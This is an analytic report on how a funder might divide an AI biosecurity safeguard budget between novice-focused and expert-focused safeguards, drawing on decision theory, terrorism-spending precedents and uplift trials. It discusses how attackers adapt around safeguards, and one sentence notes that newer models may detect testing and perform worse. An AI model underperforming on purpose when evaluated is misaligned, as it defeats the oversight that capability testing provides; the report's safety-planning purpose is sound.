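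Info-gap analysis suits a funder with a definite requirement and a fairly good starting estimate. It is less suitable here because it only tests outwards from that estimate. A plan that tolerates an error of 38% may offer no protection if the truth is far from the estimate, and disagreements about the size of the expert channel are much larger than 38%. The planner also has to judge how fast uncertainty grows in each channel relative to the other, which a funder without probabilities may find no easier than assigning them.

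### Precedents in planning and terrorism spending

Planners have used regret for large public decisions. Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret, which it calls least worst regret, when it decides each year which network reinforcements to start. Manski and two colleagues used minimax regret in 2021 to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against climate damage without deciding which of several credible climate models was right.

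Terrorism spending is closer to the problem of weapons misuse. In 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security gave $675 million to 50 urban areas under one grant programme, and critics complained that the money was not allocated according to risk. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) tried to estimate each area's share of the national risk in a way that would hold up under different views of the threat. They would have preferred to fund whatever reduced risk most cheaply, but the methods and data needed to identify it did not exist. They considered funding in proportion to risk the next best approach, because places with more risk probably offer more and larger opportunities to reduce it.

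The researchers took expected yearly deaths in each area from a commercial insurance model, under a standard, a heightened and a reduced view of the threat. They thought that underestimating a city's risk was worse than overestimating it, so they did not average the three estimates, which would have treated both errors alike. Instead, they chose the shares that minimized the sum of squared underestimates. New York received about 67% of the total, and only six areas had more than an equal share.

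They then tested these shares in 5,000 simulated futures for each of several levels of error, letting each city's true risk differ from the model's estimate by a factor of up to 100. At a factor of 10, New York's true share ranged from under 3% to 96%. Their shares produced the smallest underestimates, both on average and in the worst simulation, while shares based on population did only somewhat better than random ones. RAND acknowledged that the test favoured its own shares, because they came from the same model as the simulated futures. In a second test, built around population and population density, shares based on those two figures did best when true risks were within a factor of five of the estimates, and about as well as RAND's shares when the differences were larger.

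Like minimax regret, the study looks for a plan that avoids the worst mistakes. But it measures mistakes as errors in estimated risk, while a funder wants to avoid unnecessary harm. The two aims sometimes lead to similar splits. In the running example, dividing the budget in proportion to untreated loss would give novice-focused safeguards a share of 0.90 in state 1, 0.06 in state 2 and 0.37 at even odds, while the best shares are 0.87, 0.04 and 0.41. The "next best" approach works well there because safeguards are equally strong in both channels. If expert-focused spending were much weaker, with b = 0.5, the best novice share at even odds would be 0.50, but the proportional share would still be 0.37.

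"Robust" can mean different things. Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007) describes a 2007 RAND study of the federal programme that backs terrorism insurance. The study considered requiring insurers to cover nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks as well as conventional ones. It favoured firmer limits on insurers' liability together with a lower threshold for government support. Lempert, a co-author, called this a "robust strategy" because it dealt with insurers' uncertainty about how much they could lose. The study was about who pays after an attack, so only its method carries over to safeguards.

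Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, applied a worst-case method to a homeland security budget. They were uncertain what the decision-makers wanted, as can happen when a group cannot agree on how to weigh different harms. They evaluated each budget under the least favourable preferences consistent with what the group had said. This method tends to spread the money, but they assumed that a mixture of two plans is never worse than the worse of the two, so the result is not independent evidence for dividing a safeguard budget.

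Experts in AI biosecurity have so far preferred triggers to budget rules. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Paris workshop where participants recommended "if–then" thresholds tied to measurable indicators, for use even when nobody can quantify the full risk. Company thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 work in roughly this way. A developer can use them to decide when to add safeguards, but not how to divide money between novice-focused and expert-focused safeguards before either threshold is reached or after both have been.

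### The most extreme states decide

The minimax rules don't require a funder to choose probabilities, but the funder still has to choose the list of states. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision consists of n continuous quantities and the losses have a suitable shape, at most n + 1 states determine the minimax answer. A split is one quantity, so at most two states matter, and adding more moderate states would not change the answer. Anderson and Zachary think planners who adopt these rules often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few states.

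Suppose there is a third state, in which AI helps experts far more than anyone expected and the untreated expert loss is 64 instead of 16. The best plan in that state would give everything to expert-focused safeguards, because the novice share cannot go below zero, and would leave a loss of 4.19. Adding this state lowers the minimax regret novice share from 0.43 to 0.25, where the regrets in state 1 and the new state are both about 3.0. It lowers the minimax loss novice share from 0.40 to 0.16. These changes would be the same whether the new state had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance. A funder who minimized expected loss, giving the new state a 1% chance and treating the other two as equally likely, would lower the novice share only from 0.41 to 0.40.

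This objection is serious for weapons risk because people can always imagine something worse. An advocate of expert-focused spending could win the argument by inventing a more frightening state programme, and an advocate of novice-focused spending could respond by imagining a larger population of capable amateurs.

Manski answers that the list must be credible. He wants researchers to derive it from data and well-supported assumptions, and to keep every state these do not rule out. The laboratory trial provides some limits for novices, at least with mid-2025 models. Almost no comparable evidence exists for experts, so the expert list would rest mostly on judgement. Manski also concedes that the method covers only states that somebody has thought to list.

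Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise for planners who cannot give each state a probability but are willing to set limits, for example that an extreme scenario is less likely than the central scenario it came from. The planners can then choose the plan that does best under the least favourable probabilities within those limits. If the funder says only that the state with an expert loss of 64 has at most a 1% chance, the minimax regret split goes back to 0.43.

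The same method helps a funder who has a rough idea of the odds. One who is sure only that state 1 has between a 10% and a 40% chance would choose 0.36, which is the best split for 40%. With a range of 25% to 75%, the funder would choose 0.43, the same as with no probabilities.

### Options that nobody would choose

Adding an option can change the minimax regret plan even if the funder would reject that option. Suppose a supplier offers a package that would use the whole budget and could not be combined with anything else. It would stop all misuse by novices and half of misuse by experts. The loss with this package would be 0.5 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. The funder rejects it because its regret in state 2 would be 6.2.

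But the best achievable loss in state 1 is now 0.5 instead of 1.34, so every other plan's regret in that state rises by 0.84. The minimax regret split moves from 0.43 to 0.48, so the supplier has shifted 5% of the budget toward novice-focused safeguards by making an offer that was bound to fail. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could manipulate a real procurement in this way. The offer would not change the minimax loss or expected-loss splits.

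They also show that no small change to minimax regret removes its sensitivity to the list of options. Any rule that depends continuously on regrets, never rates an option worse when its regrets fall, and ignores irrelevant options amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

Defenders of minimax regret cite eight principles by the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply the rule. Under two of them, a new option can change the choice only if it is itself chosen or does better than every existing option in at least one state. The supplier's package meets the second condition because it shows that a funder could do better in state 1 than anyone had realised. A defender can say this matters because it raises the stakes of being wrong about state 1. The defence is weak, because a funder who has rejected the package cannot get its results, and the losses from the remaining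 plans are the same as before. In practice, the funder can fix the list of realistic options before calculating anything and check whether doubtful ones change the answer. Here, the move to 0.48 would raise the expected loss at even odds by only about 2%.

A related problem can arise when funders judge grants one at a time. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in scenario A if it goes ahead and 4 in scenario B if it does not, with no cost otherwise. Considered alone, each project should go ahead, because a worst case of 3 is better than a worst case of 4. Considered together, only one should go ahead, because the worst case is 4 with one project, 6 with both and 8 with neither. A foundation that approved each safeguard proposal on its own worst case could end up with a portfolio whose overall worst case is worse than it needed to be.

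### Is some probability always implied?

Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities, object that a funder who refuses to state probabilities is using them anyway. In the running example, the expected-loss formula gives a split of 0.43 when state 1 has about a 52% chance and 0.40 when it has about a 47% chance. A funder who chooses 0.43 therefore acts like someone who believes state 1 has about a 52% chance. Bayesians think the funder should state that probability so that others can challenge it.

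The claim holds for the running example because the split can take any value and the loss curves are convex. It can fail when the choice is from a short list of plans. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three plans, whose costs across three scenarios are 4, 3 and 3 for the first, 0, 5 and 2 for the second, and 5, 0 and 0 for the third. The first plan has the lowest worst-case cost and the lowest worst-case regret, but whatever probabilities one assigns, another plan has a lower average cost. A Bayesian would take this as a reason to reject the minimax choice.

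Defenders of minimax regret deny that any probability it implies is a belief. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) explains that a planner's equilibrium choice in an imaginary game against nature, in which nature tries to make regret as large as possible, is a minimax regret choice. The implied 52% describes nature's strategy in that game. It comes from the sizes of the losses, so new evidence about which state is true would not change it unless that evidence ruled out a state or changed its losses.

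That answers the charge of hidden belief but reveals a practical drawback. A funder with good reason to think that state 1 has only a 10% chance would do best with a split of 0.15, for an expected loss of 2.28. Staying at 0.43 would raise the expected loss to 3.09, about 36% more. If state 1 had a 90% chance, staying at 0.43 would make the expected loss about 35% higher than under the best split. Minimax regret and expected loss recommend nearly the same split in the example only because the funder started with even odds, which are close to the implied 52%.

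A funder can also hedge while using probabilities. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) shows that planners who use probabilities will generally divide the treatment too if their concern about regret grows faster than the regret itself. With constant returns and even odds, minimising the average of squared regret gives a split of 0.22, while minimising expected loss gives 0. A funder who has probabilities but fears a very large mistake could use this approach. The funder would have to judge how much worse a large mistake is than a small one, and the split would change with the probabilities, so evidence about the two channels would still matter.

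## When attackers respond to the split

The rules described so far assume that the funder's choice does not change the sizes of the two channels. That assumption works for storms, but Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that attackers can adapt to what defenders spend. A terrorist group that an AI model keeps refusing to help might hire a specialist instead, and a trained team that cannot get help with a new weapon might settle for a known one.

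The Iowa budget model leaves out attackers' responses to defensive spending. Akbari and MacKenzie give a bomb attack a fixed 2.4% chance per year, just as they give a severe flood a 45% chance. In the model, a project can lower the chance of a bombing, but spending against bombs never makes a cyberattack more likely.

### One group with two routes

Suppose a single group can choose between the novice route, in which untrained members rely on AI, and the expert route, in which a trained team uses AI. N and E are now the yearly harm the group would cause by each route if the funder spent nothing. The group sees the split and takes whichever route would still cause more harm. The funder's loss is then the larger of N·e^(−ax) and E·e^(−b(1−x)), not their sum. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for novices and experts, and the numbers are again invented.

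If the expert route has more harm remaining, the funder should move money to it, because a dollar spent on the other route does nothing while the group isn't going that way. This stays true until the two are equal:

N·e^(−ax) = E·e^(−b(1−x))

Solving for x as before gives

x = [b + ln(N/E)] / (a + b)

The earlier optimum for two separate groups had ln(aN/bE) in place of ln(N/E), so the two answers differ by ln(a/b)/(a + b). They are the same when a = b, because another dollar then removes the same fraction of the remaining harm on either route, and equal remaining harm means equal returns. With untreated losses of 5 and 8.5 and a = b = 3, both formulas give 0.41.

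With a still at 3, the answers separate when expert-focused safeguards are weaker or stronger:

| Strength of expert-focused spending (b) | Best split, two separate groups | Best split, one group that can switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

When expert-focused safeguards are very weak, a funder facing separate groups does more good by spending on novice-focused safeguards. A funder facing a group that can switch routes should spend on expert-focused safeguards instead. Even if those safeguards get the whole budget, the expert route still has 5.16 units of harm remaining, compared with 5 on the unguarded novice route, so the group ignores the novice route and money spent there has no effect.

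A poor split also does more harm when attackers can switch routes. When the groups were separate, splitting effort equally (a = b = 3) raised the expected loss by less than 4%. With the same split, a group that can switch would take the expert route and cause 1.90 units of harm instead of 1.45, an increase of 30%.

The contrast is sharpest when every dollar does as much good as the last. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares random and strategic risks under this assumption. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread it so as to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of funding sites in proportion to their risk.

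The same thing happens in the running example. With constant returns and even odds, the earlier calculation put the whole budget into expert-focused safeguards. A group that could switch would then take the novice route and cause the full 5 units of harm. Spending 0.31 of the budget on novice-focused safeguards would cut the harm to 3.78 units. So even a funder who rejects both diminishing returns and minimax regret has a reason to divide the money.

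The group may also have a third option, which is to hire a specialist who doesn't need AI. No safeguard in the budget, including refusals and account monitoring, would affect this option. Suppose it would cause 2 units of harm a year. Once spending has reduced the harm from both AI routes to 2 units, which takes about 79% of the budget, spending the remaining 21% does not further reduce the harm from this group.

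### When the attacker's aims are unknown

The analysis so far assumes that the group wants exactly what the funder fears most. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops that assumption. In its model, the attacker sees the defences and strikes one location, but the defender does not know how much the attacker values each one. Bier notes in a 2005 summary with the same title that the locations could equally be different types of attack on one city, which is closer to the choice between routes.

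Protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely. The best plan sometimes leaves a target undefended, especially when the budget is small and the targets differ greatly in value. A target can also be too secure, so that the defender would do better with weaker protection there even if stronger protection were free.

Suppose a group cares only about succeeding. Its chance is 2% by the novice route and 3% by the expert route, where a success would kill ten times as many people, so it takes the expert route. If weaker novice safeguards raised its chance on the novice route to 4%, it would switch, and expected deaths would fall by 87%. This is a poor argument for removing filters, because novices with no other route would also be more likely to succeed. But it shows that spending on novice safeguards can do harm if it pushes capable groups toward deadlier attacks.

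Bier and colleagues also let the attacker choose an alternative to attacking. As that alternative improves, the best level of defence can rise or fall. If the alternative is poor, a slight improvement makes defences more useful, because they may now deter the attacker. If it is already attractive, few would attack anyway, so extra defence does little. Mauroni's angry loner, who could much more easily buy a gun, already has an attractive alternative. Novice-focused spending would do more to deter people who are set on a biological attack but close to giving up.

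They also found that a single defender does better than several who each protect one target. Separate defenders spend too much, because part of each one's spending only shifts the attacker toward someone else. AI developers are in this position, since a company that hardens its model may send some attackers to a competitor's model or to open-source tools. The harm prevented overall may therefore be smaller than the company's count of blocked users suggests. Bier adds that defenders may instead spend too little when each one's defence also protects others, because each relies on the rest.

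### Showing the defences or hiding them

In the model of Bier and colleagues, the defender prefers to make the allocation public because moving first and openly can steer the attacker toward less damaging choices. Bier lists exceptions, including defences that come in indivisible units, such as air marshals on some flights but not others, and attackers who infer what is valuable from what the defender protects.

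*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) examines a defender who knows more than the attacker about which sites are weak. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage if the attacker strikes there, but may also reveal that the site is weak. If another dollar improves weak sites no more than strong ones, secrecy generally matters more, and the defender divides the money the same way regardless of which sites are weak. If another dollar improves weak sites more, protecting them can matter more than secrecy.

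A developer has this kind of private knowledge. If its tests showed that its expert-focused safeguards were failing, suddenly and visibly moving money toward them might help a hostile team find the weakness. The developer could avoid this by making the improvement hard to see, which is easier for account monitoring than for refusals. Powell's result depends on attackers noticing the spending and drawing the right conclusion from it.

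A defender can use regret to plan for such attackers as well as for uncertain states of the world. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) considers a defender with a limited number of sensors for detecting attacks that unfold in stages. The attacker is one of several types, each with its own goal, and responds to the sensors in whatever way best serves that goal. The defender places the sensors to minimize its maximum regret across the types.

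The two states of the running example can be treated as two types of attacker, one more dangerous by the novice route and the other by the expert route. If each type could switch routes, the minimax regret split would be 0.42, compared with 0.43 when the groups were separate. The regret would be 1.90 for either type.

Ma and colleagues assume that the defender knows every possible type of attacker and how an attack would proceed, and that the types differ only in their goals. They illustrate the method on a simulated grid. Novices and experts differ mainly in ability, so the method would need a separate model of each group's abilities before it could help much in dividing this budget.

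### The dispute over fixed probabilities

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem in its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment, which divided a bioterrorist attack into 17 stages, from the decision to attack to the response. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome at each stage, including terrorists' choices.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008. In *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of its report, the committee argued that probabilities of terrorist choices should be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". It said fixed values are inappropriate when terrorists can see what the government does and react. The assessment's probability that terrorists would choose a weapon would stay the same even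 if scientists discovered that the weapon was far more effective than they had thought.

The committee proposed several replacements in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. In one, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The committee called this model very conservative, noting that the government does better than it predicts if terrorists want something other than maximum damage. The committee advised against basing decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

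In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) mainly objected that terrorists cannot know which early choices will lead to the most harm, since even the government's own models cannot always predict this. A realistic model would need data on how much harm terrorists expect to cause, which nobody has. DHS also said that the analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims, and that a simpler analysis run alongside the main one confirmed 75% to 80% of the main analysis's priorities.

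DHS was defending its own work, but its point about foresight is good. A group deciding between an untrained member with a chatbot and a hired scientist may badly misjudge both. Its reply about the analysts is weaker. They may well have thought about terrorists' aims, but a probability they set before the government spends money cannot change in response to the spending, which was the committee's complaint. Specialists remained divided. Rios and Rios Insua cite Ezell and colleagues as defenders of the standard methods, and Cox and Brown among the critics who warn against treating terrorists' actions like random accidents.

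### Who can actually switch

The models above assume that attackers can choose freely between the novice and expert routes, but most novices cannot. A biology student whom a chatbot refuses to help cannot become a trained team, however little the funder spends on safeguards against experts. The earlier model of two separate groups describes such people better.

Organised groups have more freedom to adapt because they may be able to recruit a specialist, though that takes money and contacts, and a scientist they approach might report them. Trained teams can switch from new weapons to known ones. That would usually be less harmful, so expert-focused safeguards that cause this switch still do some good.

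A funder who is unsure how common switching is can give each model a probability. If a = b = 3, the probabilities make no difference, because the recommended novice share is 0.41 in both models. If expert-focused safeguards are weak, with b = 0.5, a funder who gave the switching model a 10% chance would lower the novice share from 0.50 to 0.47, and one who gave it a 50% chance would lower the share to 0.31. Switching therefore matters most for a funder who thinks one set of safeguards works much better than the other.

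Attackers also do not see defenders' budgets. They can discover refusals by asking questions, and companies announce some of their safeguards, but monitoring and the security of model weights are harder to observe. Bier notes that if attackers cannot see the defences, their choice of target depends on their own preferences and not on the spending. Fixed probabilities are then more accurate. A safeguard also cannot redirect people who hardly notice it, and most novices in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed hardly to notice the safeguards. Stronger safeguards would be more noticeable, so attackers might begin to switch just as the safeguards started to work.

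### When AI turns novices into experts

AI itself could open the expert route to people without training. In the earlier invented example, a million novices caused 100 expected deaths a year, and so did a thousand expert teams. If a new model gave 1% of the novices an expert team's chance of success and ability to do harm, and they tried no more often than before, those 10,000 people would together make one attempt a century, as the expert teams do. They would cause 100 expected deaths a year, up from one without the model.

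By the definitions used here, the added deaths belong to the novice channel because the attackers have no specialist training. But narrow filters on known weapons would prevent few of these deaths. The wide limits on advanced questions, which count as expert-focused, would prevent more. A funder should therefore divide money by the kind of help attackers need rather than by their training. In the running example, doubling the untreated loss on the expert route lowers the best novice share from 0.41 to 0.30.

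The evidence that AI can do this is thin. Chan and colleagues describe a system of cooperating AI models that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Anthropic's tests with general microbiologists also offer some support, but the participants had PhDs and worked on paper. In the laboratory trial, AI gave complete beginners no measurable gain on the core tasks.

These results suggest that partly trained people would move up first. They are also the most able to switch between routes, and tests on complete beginners could miss this change altogether.

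## Which evidence would change the split

A funder can also pay for research that reduces the uncertainty about the two channels. This research helps only if some result would change how the funder divides the money, and its worth depends on how much harm the better split would prevent. Decision analysts call that worth the value of information and have well-established methods for estimating it. Nobody appears to have applied them to novice-focused and expert-focused safeguards, so the numbers here again come from the invented example.

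### Learning the true state

The value of perfect information is how much the funder's expected loss would fall if the funder could learn the true state before choosing a split. At even odds, the best split is 0.41 and the expected loss is 2.91. A funder who learned that state 1 was true would choose 0.87 and lose 1.34, while one who learned that state 2 was true would choose 0.04 and lose 1.79. The average of these two losses is 1.56, so perfect information is worth 2.91 − 1.56 = 1.35, nearly half of the expected loss without it.

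No real study could be worth more than that, because none removes all doubt. The value of sample information is the same calculation for a study that can be wrong. Suppose a study identifies the true state 80% of the time, whichever state that is. A result in favour of state 1 raises its probability from 50% to 80%, and the expected untreated losses become

N = 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4

E = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.0

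The best split is then 0.60, with an expected loss of 2.43. If the result favours state 2, N = 2.6 and E = 13.0, so the best split is 0.23, with an expected loss of 2.59. The two results are equally likely, so the expected loss with the study is 2.51, which is 0.40 lower than without it.

| How often the study is right | Split if it favours state 1 | Split if it favours state 2 | Expected loss | Value of the study | Most the funder should pay (share of budget) |
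|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 2.87 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 2.51 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.15 | 2.15 | 0.76 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.04 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 37% |

The last column assumes that the funder pays for the study out of the safeguard budget and uses the result straight away. At the price shown there, using the result prevents exactly as much harm as the safeguards that the money would otherwise have bought.

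Weak studies have very little value. A study that is right 60% of the time, for example, has 3% of the value of perfect information, because it moves the split only slightly and a split close to the best one works almost as well.

### Learning about one channel

Partial information means learning one quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain. In the two-state example it is as good as perfect information, because a funder who learned that the novice loss was 9 would know that state 1 was true. Real uncertainties about the two channels are less closely linked. If the novice loss is instead 9 or 1 and the expert loss is 1 or 16, with all four combinations equally likely, the averages don't change, so the best split is still 0.41 and the expected loss is still 2.91.

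Learning both losses would now be worth 0.68, learning only the novice loss 0.31, and learning only the expert loss 0.41. The expert loss is more useful to learn because its possible values are further apart. This is probably also true outside the example, because almost nobody has measured how much AI helps experts in practice.

### When a study is worth nothing

Nearly any informative result moves the split a little if returns diminish, but many results don't move it at all if returns are constant. In the constant-returns version of the example, the whole budget goes to expert-focused safeguards unless state 1 is more than 65% likely. A study that is right 60% of the time can raise the probability of state 1 from 50% to 60% or lower it to 40%. The funder gives everything to expert-focused safeguards in both cases, so the study doesn't reduce the expected loss, which stays at 6.70.

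A better study can be just as useless to a funder who starts out more confident. Suppose the funder gives state 1 a 25% chance and the study is right 80% of the time. A result in favour of state 1 would raise that probability only to 57%, still below 65%. For a funder who started at even odds, the same study would be worth 1.36.

A study also leaves the split unchanged, whatever the returns, if it changes the untreated losses in both channels by the same proportion. Suppose researchers found that an epidemic would kill twice as many people as they had thought, whoever started it. Both untreated losses would double, so their ratio and the split of 0.41 would stay the same. The finding would still be a good reason to spend more in total.

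The funder's starting odds also matter when returns diminish. The 80% study is worth 0.40 at even odds, but only 0.11 if the funder initially gives state 1 a 10% chance and 0.16 if the funder gives it a 90% chance. People who disagree about the odds will therefore disagree about which research to fund. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar pattern among forecasters debating AI risk in general. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were mostly about whether AI can be made to follow human intentions, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm.

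### Existing methods

The closest precedent is Barrett (2017), *Value of GCR Information*, where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. To avoid putting a dollar value on the survival of civilisation, Barrett measured options by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe per dollar. He then asked how much a funder could pay for research before researching and then acting became less cost-effective than acting without the research.

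He illustrated this with asteroid and comet impacts and nuclear war, comparing a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion food stockpile for all of humanity. When the analysis included nuclear war, the stockpile had an 80% chance of being more cost-effective, and perfect information was worth $2 billion. Without nuclear war, the asteroid programme had a 99.9% chance of being more cost-effective, yet perfect information was still worth $400 million.

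Barrett's formula can give research a positive value even if the research doesn't change which option is best. By the definition used here, such research is worth nothing, because the same money goes to the same place and prevents the same harm. Some of the $400 million may come from this difference. Barrett also leaves out budget limits, the timing of decisions and the actual cost of research, which matter a great deal to a safeguard funder. His practical advice is easier to apply here. He suggests starting with a broad, shallow model and rough ranges for every quantity, then using value-of-information calculations to decide where to add detail.

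The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to find informative questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. They turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight forecasters rated how much they would learn from the answer to each one.

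The questions that could be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Even so, the best question would have resolved only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with about 0.3% for the best popular question. The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, and there were only eight raters.

The "value of information" in McCaslin and colleagues' work measures how much a person's beliefs are expected to change, which can be quite different from how much a decision improves. In the running example, the 80% study would resolve 28% of the uncertainty about the true state and provide 30% of the value of perfect information, so the two measures are nearly equal. With constant returns, the 60% study would still resolve 3% of the uncertainty but would not improve the decision. A discovery that doubled the danger from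 both channels could change beliefs enormously without changing the split.

A funder could combine the two methods by asking experts which findings would change their estimate of each channel, then calculating how each finding would change the split. Published forecasts do not separate the channels, so even a survey that did would add information, and it would cost far less than a laboratory trial.

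### Comparing five possible studies

When safeguards are equally strong in both channels (a = b = 3), doubling the estimated loss in one channel moves ln 2 / 6, or about 12%, of the budget toward that channel. A tenfold increase moves about 38%.

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of studies for this decision. The order in this table is a judgement based on how far each study could change the split, how reliable its result would be, how much it would cost, and how long it would take. The splits use the example's invented numbers and start from 0.41.

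| Study, in order of priority | What it informs | Where the split could move | Cost and delay | Why the result may be unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of how well each safeguard works | Strength of spending (a and b) | 0.19 to 0.50, or 0 if attackers can switch routes | Low; weeks or months | Testers may miss what attackers would find |
| Laboratory trial with experts | Expert loss (E) | 0.30 to 0.53 | High; probably more than a year | Few recruits and no agreed score |
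| Repeat novice trial with current models | Novice loss (N) | 0.30 to 0.55 | Moderate; about a year | Very low success rates |
| Intelligence on who attempts attacks | N, E and how easily attackers switch | 0.03 to 0.80 | Mostly secret; continuous | Attackers hide, and most attempts go unseen |
| Better estimates of harm per event | N and E | No change if the finding applies equally to both | Low; months | No comparable events to check against |

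**Tests of safeguards.** Suppose the funder knows that novice-focused safeguards have a strength of 3 but thinks expert-focused safeguards are equally likely to have a strength of 3 or 0.5. If novices and experts are separate groups, learning which is true would move the novice share to 0.41 or 0.50 and would be worth only 0.02. If a single group can switch between the novice and expert routes, it would move the share to 0.41 or 0 and would be worth 0.59. With separate groups, learning whether novice-focused safeguards are strong or weak would be worth 0.08, because the novice share would fall to 0.19 if they were weak.

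These tests rank first because they are fairly cheap, a developer can repeat them for every new model, and a developer that finds a weak safeguard can repair it as well as move money. For separate groups, their effect on the split alone would not put them first. Anterola and colleagues list the measurements that an audit of restricted access would need for cyber attacks, including how often identity checks approve the wrong person, how often misuse escapes monitoring, and how well the model's weights resist theft. They had to guess the effect of such restrictions, and they warn that public figures may not exist for some of these measurements.

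If a laboratory trial with experts led the funder to double the estimated expert loss, the split would fall to 0.30. If the trial led the funder to halve the estimate, the split would rise to 0.53. The trial would have to be large to give a clear answer. Righetti assumed that AI might double the share of biology PhDs who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%. Researchers would need about 80 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The novice trial had about that many people in each group, but specialists are much harder to recruit.

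The paper-based trials that developers run now are too small to substitute for a full trial. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 multiplied biologists' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a signal. With so few participants, the difference between the two models could be noise. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested and perform worse, and outside researchers cannot repeat the exercises. Before anyone pays for a full trial, pilot studies of the kind METR recommends could at least establish whether experts' work can be scored consistently.

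**Repeating the novice trial** would be easier, because the tasks, scoring and laboratory arrangements already exist. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues said a 25% success rate with AI would more than double their estimate of outbreak risk. If the novice loss in the example rose in the same proportion, the split would rise from 0.41 to 0.55.

The middle half of forecasters' estimates for the AI group in a 2026 repeat of the trial ran only from 6% to 7.5%. That range looks too narrow, because the same forecasters had badly misjudged the first trial. A funder who shared their confidence would expect to learn very little from the repeat.

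A repeat of the same size would probably detect a jump from 5% to 25%, which needs fewer than 50 people in each group. Detecting a doubling from the internet group's actual 6.6% would require more than 300 in each. Adding participants with a biology degree and some laboratory practice could make a repeat more useful, since AI may bring partly trained people up to a dangerous level first.

Intelligence on how often novices attempt attacks produces the widest range in the table. If they made ten times as many attempts as the funder thought, the split would rise to 0.80, and if they made a tenth as many, it would fall to 0.03. Much of the disagreement about risk also seems to concern matters such as this. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the novice trial had a median estimate of outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone in the study by Parry and colleagues. That gap is tiny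 beside the 200-fold spread in the estimates, so people who understood novices' laboratory skills better did not see the danger very differently.

Intelligence ranks fourth because most funders cannot obtain it and the evidence is hard to interpret. If an agency finds no plots, there may be none, or the plotters may be careful. A source that is right only 60% of the time would be of very little use, however dramatic its reports. A government that already collects intelligence should probably move it to the top of the list. AI developers could contribute by reporting how many blocked accounts appeared to belong to trained scientists, although these reports would leave out attackers the developers never noticed.

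Evidence about harm per event would change the split mainly by showing how much worse an expert's attack would be than a novice's. If that ratio were ten times the assumed value, the best novice share would fall to 0.03. Better epidemic models would be fairly cheap, but many of their results would apply equally to novices and experts and so would not affect the split. Evidence about the ratio is scarce, and collecting it could mean studying how to make attacks worse, which is the most dangerous research on the list.

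### Results that go out of date and the cost of waiting

The models tested in the novice trial were more than a year old by the time scientists had reanalysed it. Results from old models can still be evidence about current ones, but weaker evidence. If AI progress reduced the accuracy of the 80% study to 60% before its results came out, the study's value would fall from 0.40 to 0.04.

A trial that finds large uplift gives a funder more lasting guidance than an equally accurate trial that finds little or none. Newer models will usually help people at least as much as older ones, so a finding of large uplift remains useful for years unless developers add stronger safeguards, while a finding of little uplift may hold only until the next model.

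Speed can matter more than accuracy. Suppose one study is right 80% of the time and takes a year, while another is right 70% of the time and gives an answer immediately. The slow study has a value of 0.40 for each year the funder can use its result, and the quick one has a value of 0.17. If progress makes both results obsolete 18 months from now, the slow study saves 0.20 and the quick one 0.25. The slow study is better only if the results stay useful for more than about 21 months from now. This is another reason to put safeguard tests ahead of laboratory trials.

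Waiting for evidence before spending anything would be a serious mistake. A funder who spent nothing for a year would face the full untreated loss of 13.5 instead of 2.91. The 80% study would take about 27 years to make up the difference, and even perfect information would take nearly eight. These figures ignore the good that the unspent money could do later, but that would have to be very large to close the gap. The funder can set the split at 0.41 and start the study now, then change the split when the result arrives.

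Early information is more useful when spending is hard to reverse. A monitoring contract may run for years, and a government will not repeal a screening law after one trial. A short delay for a quick test may be reasonable before such a commitment, provided the funder keeps paying for existing safeguards.

### Studies that could help attackers

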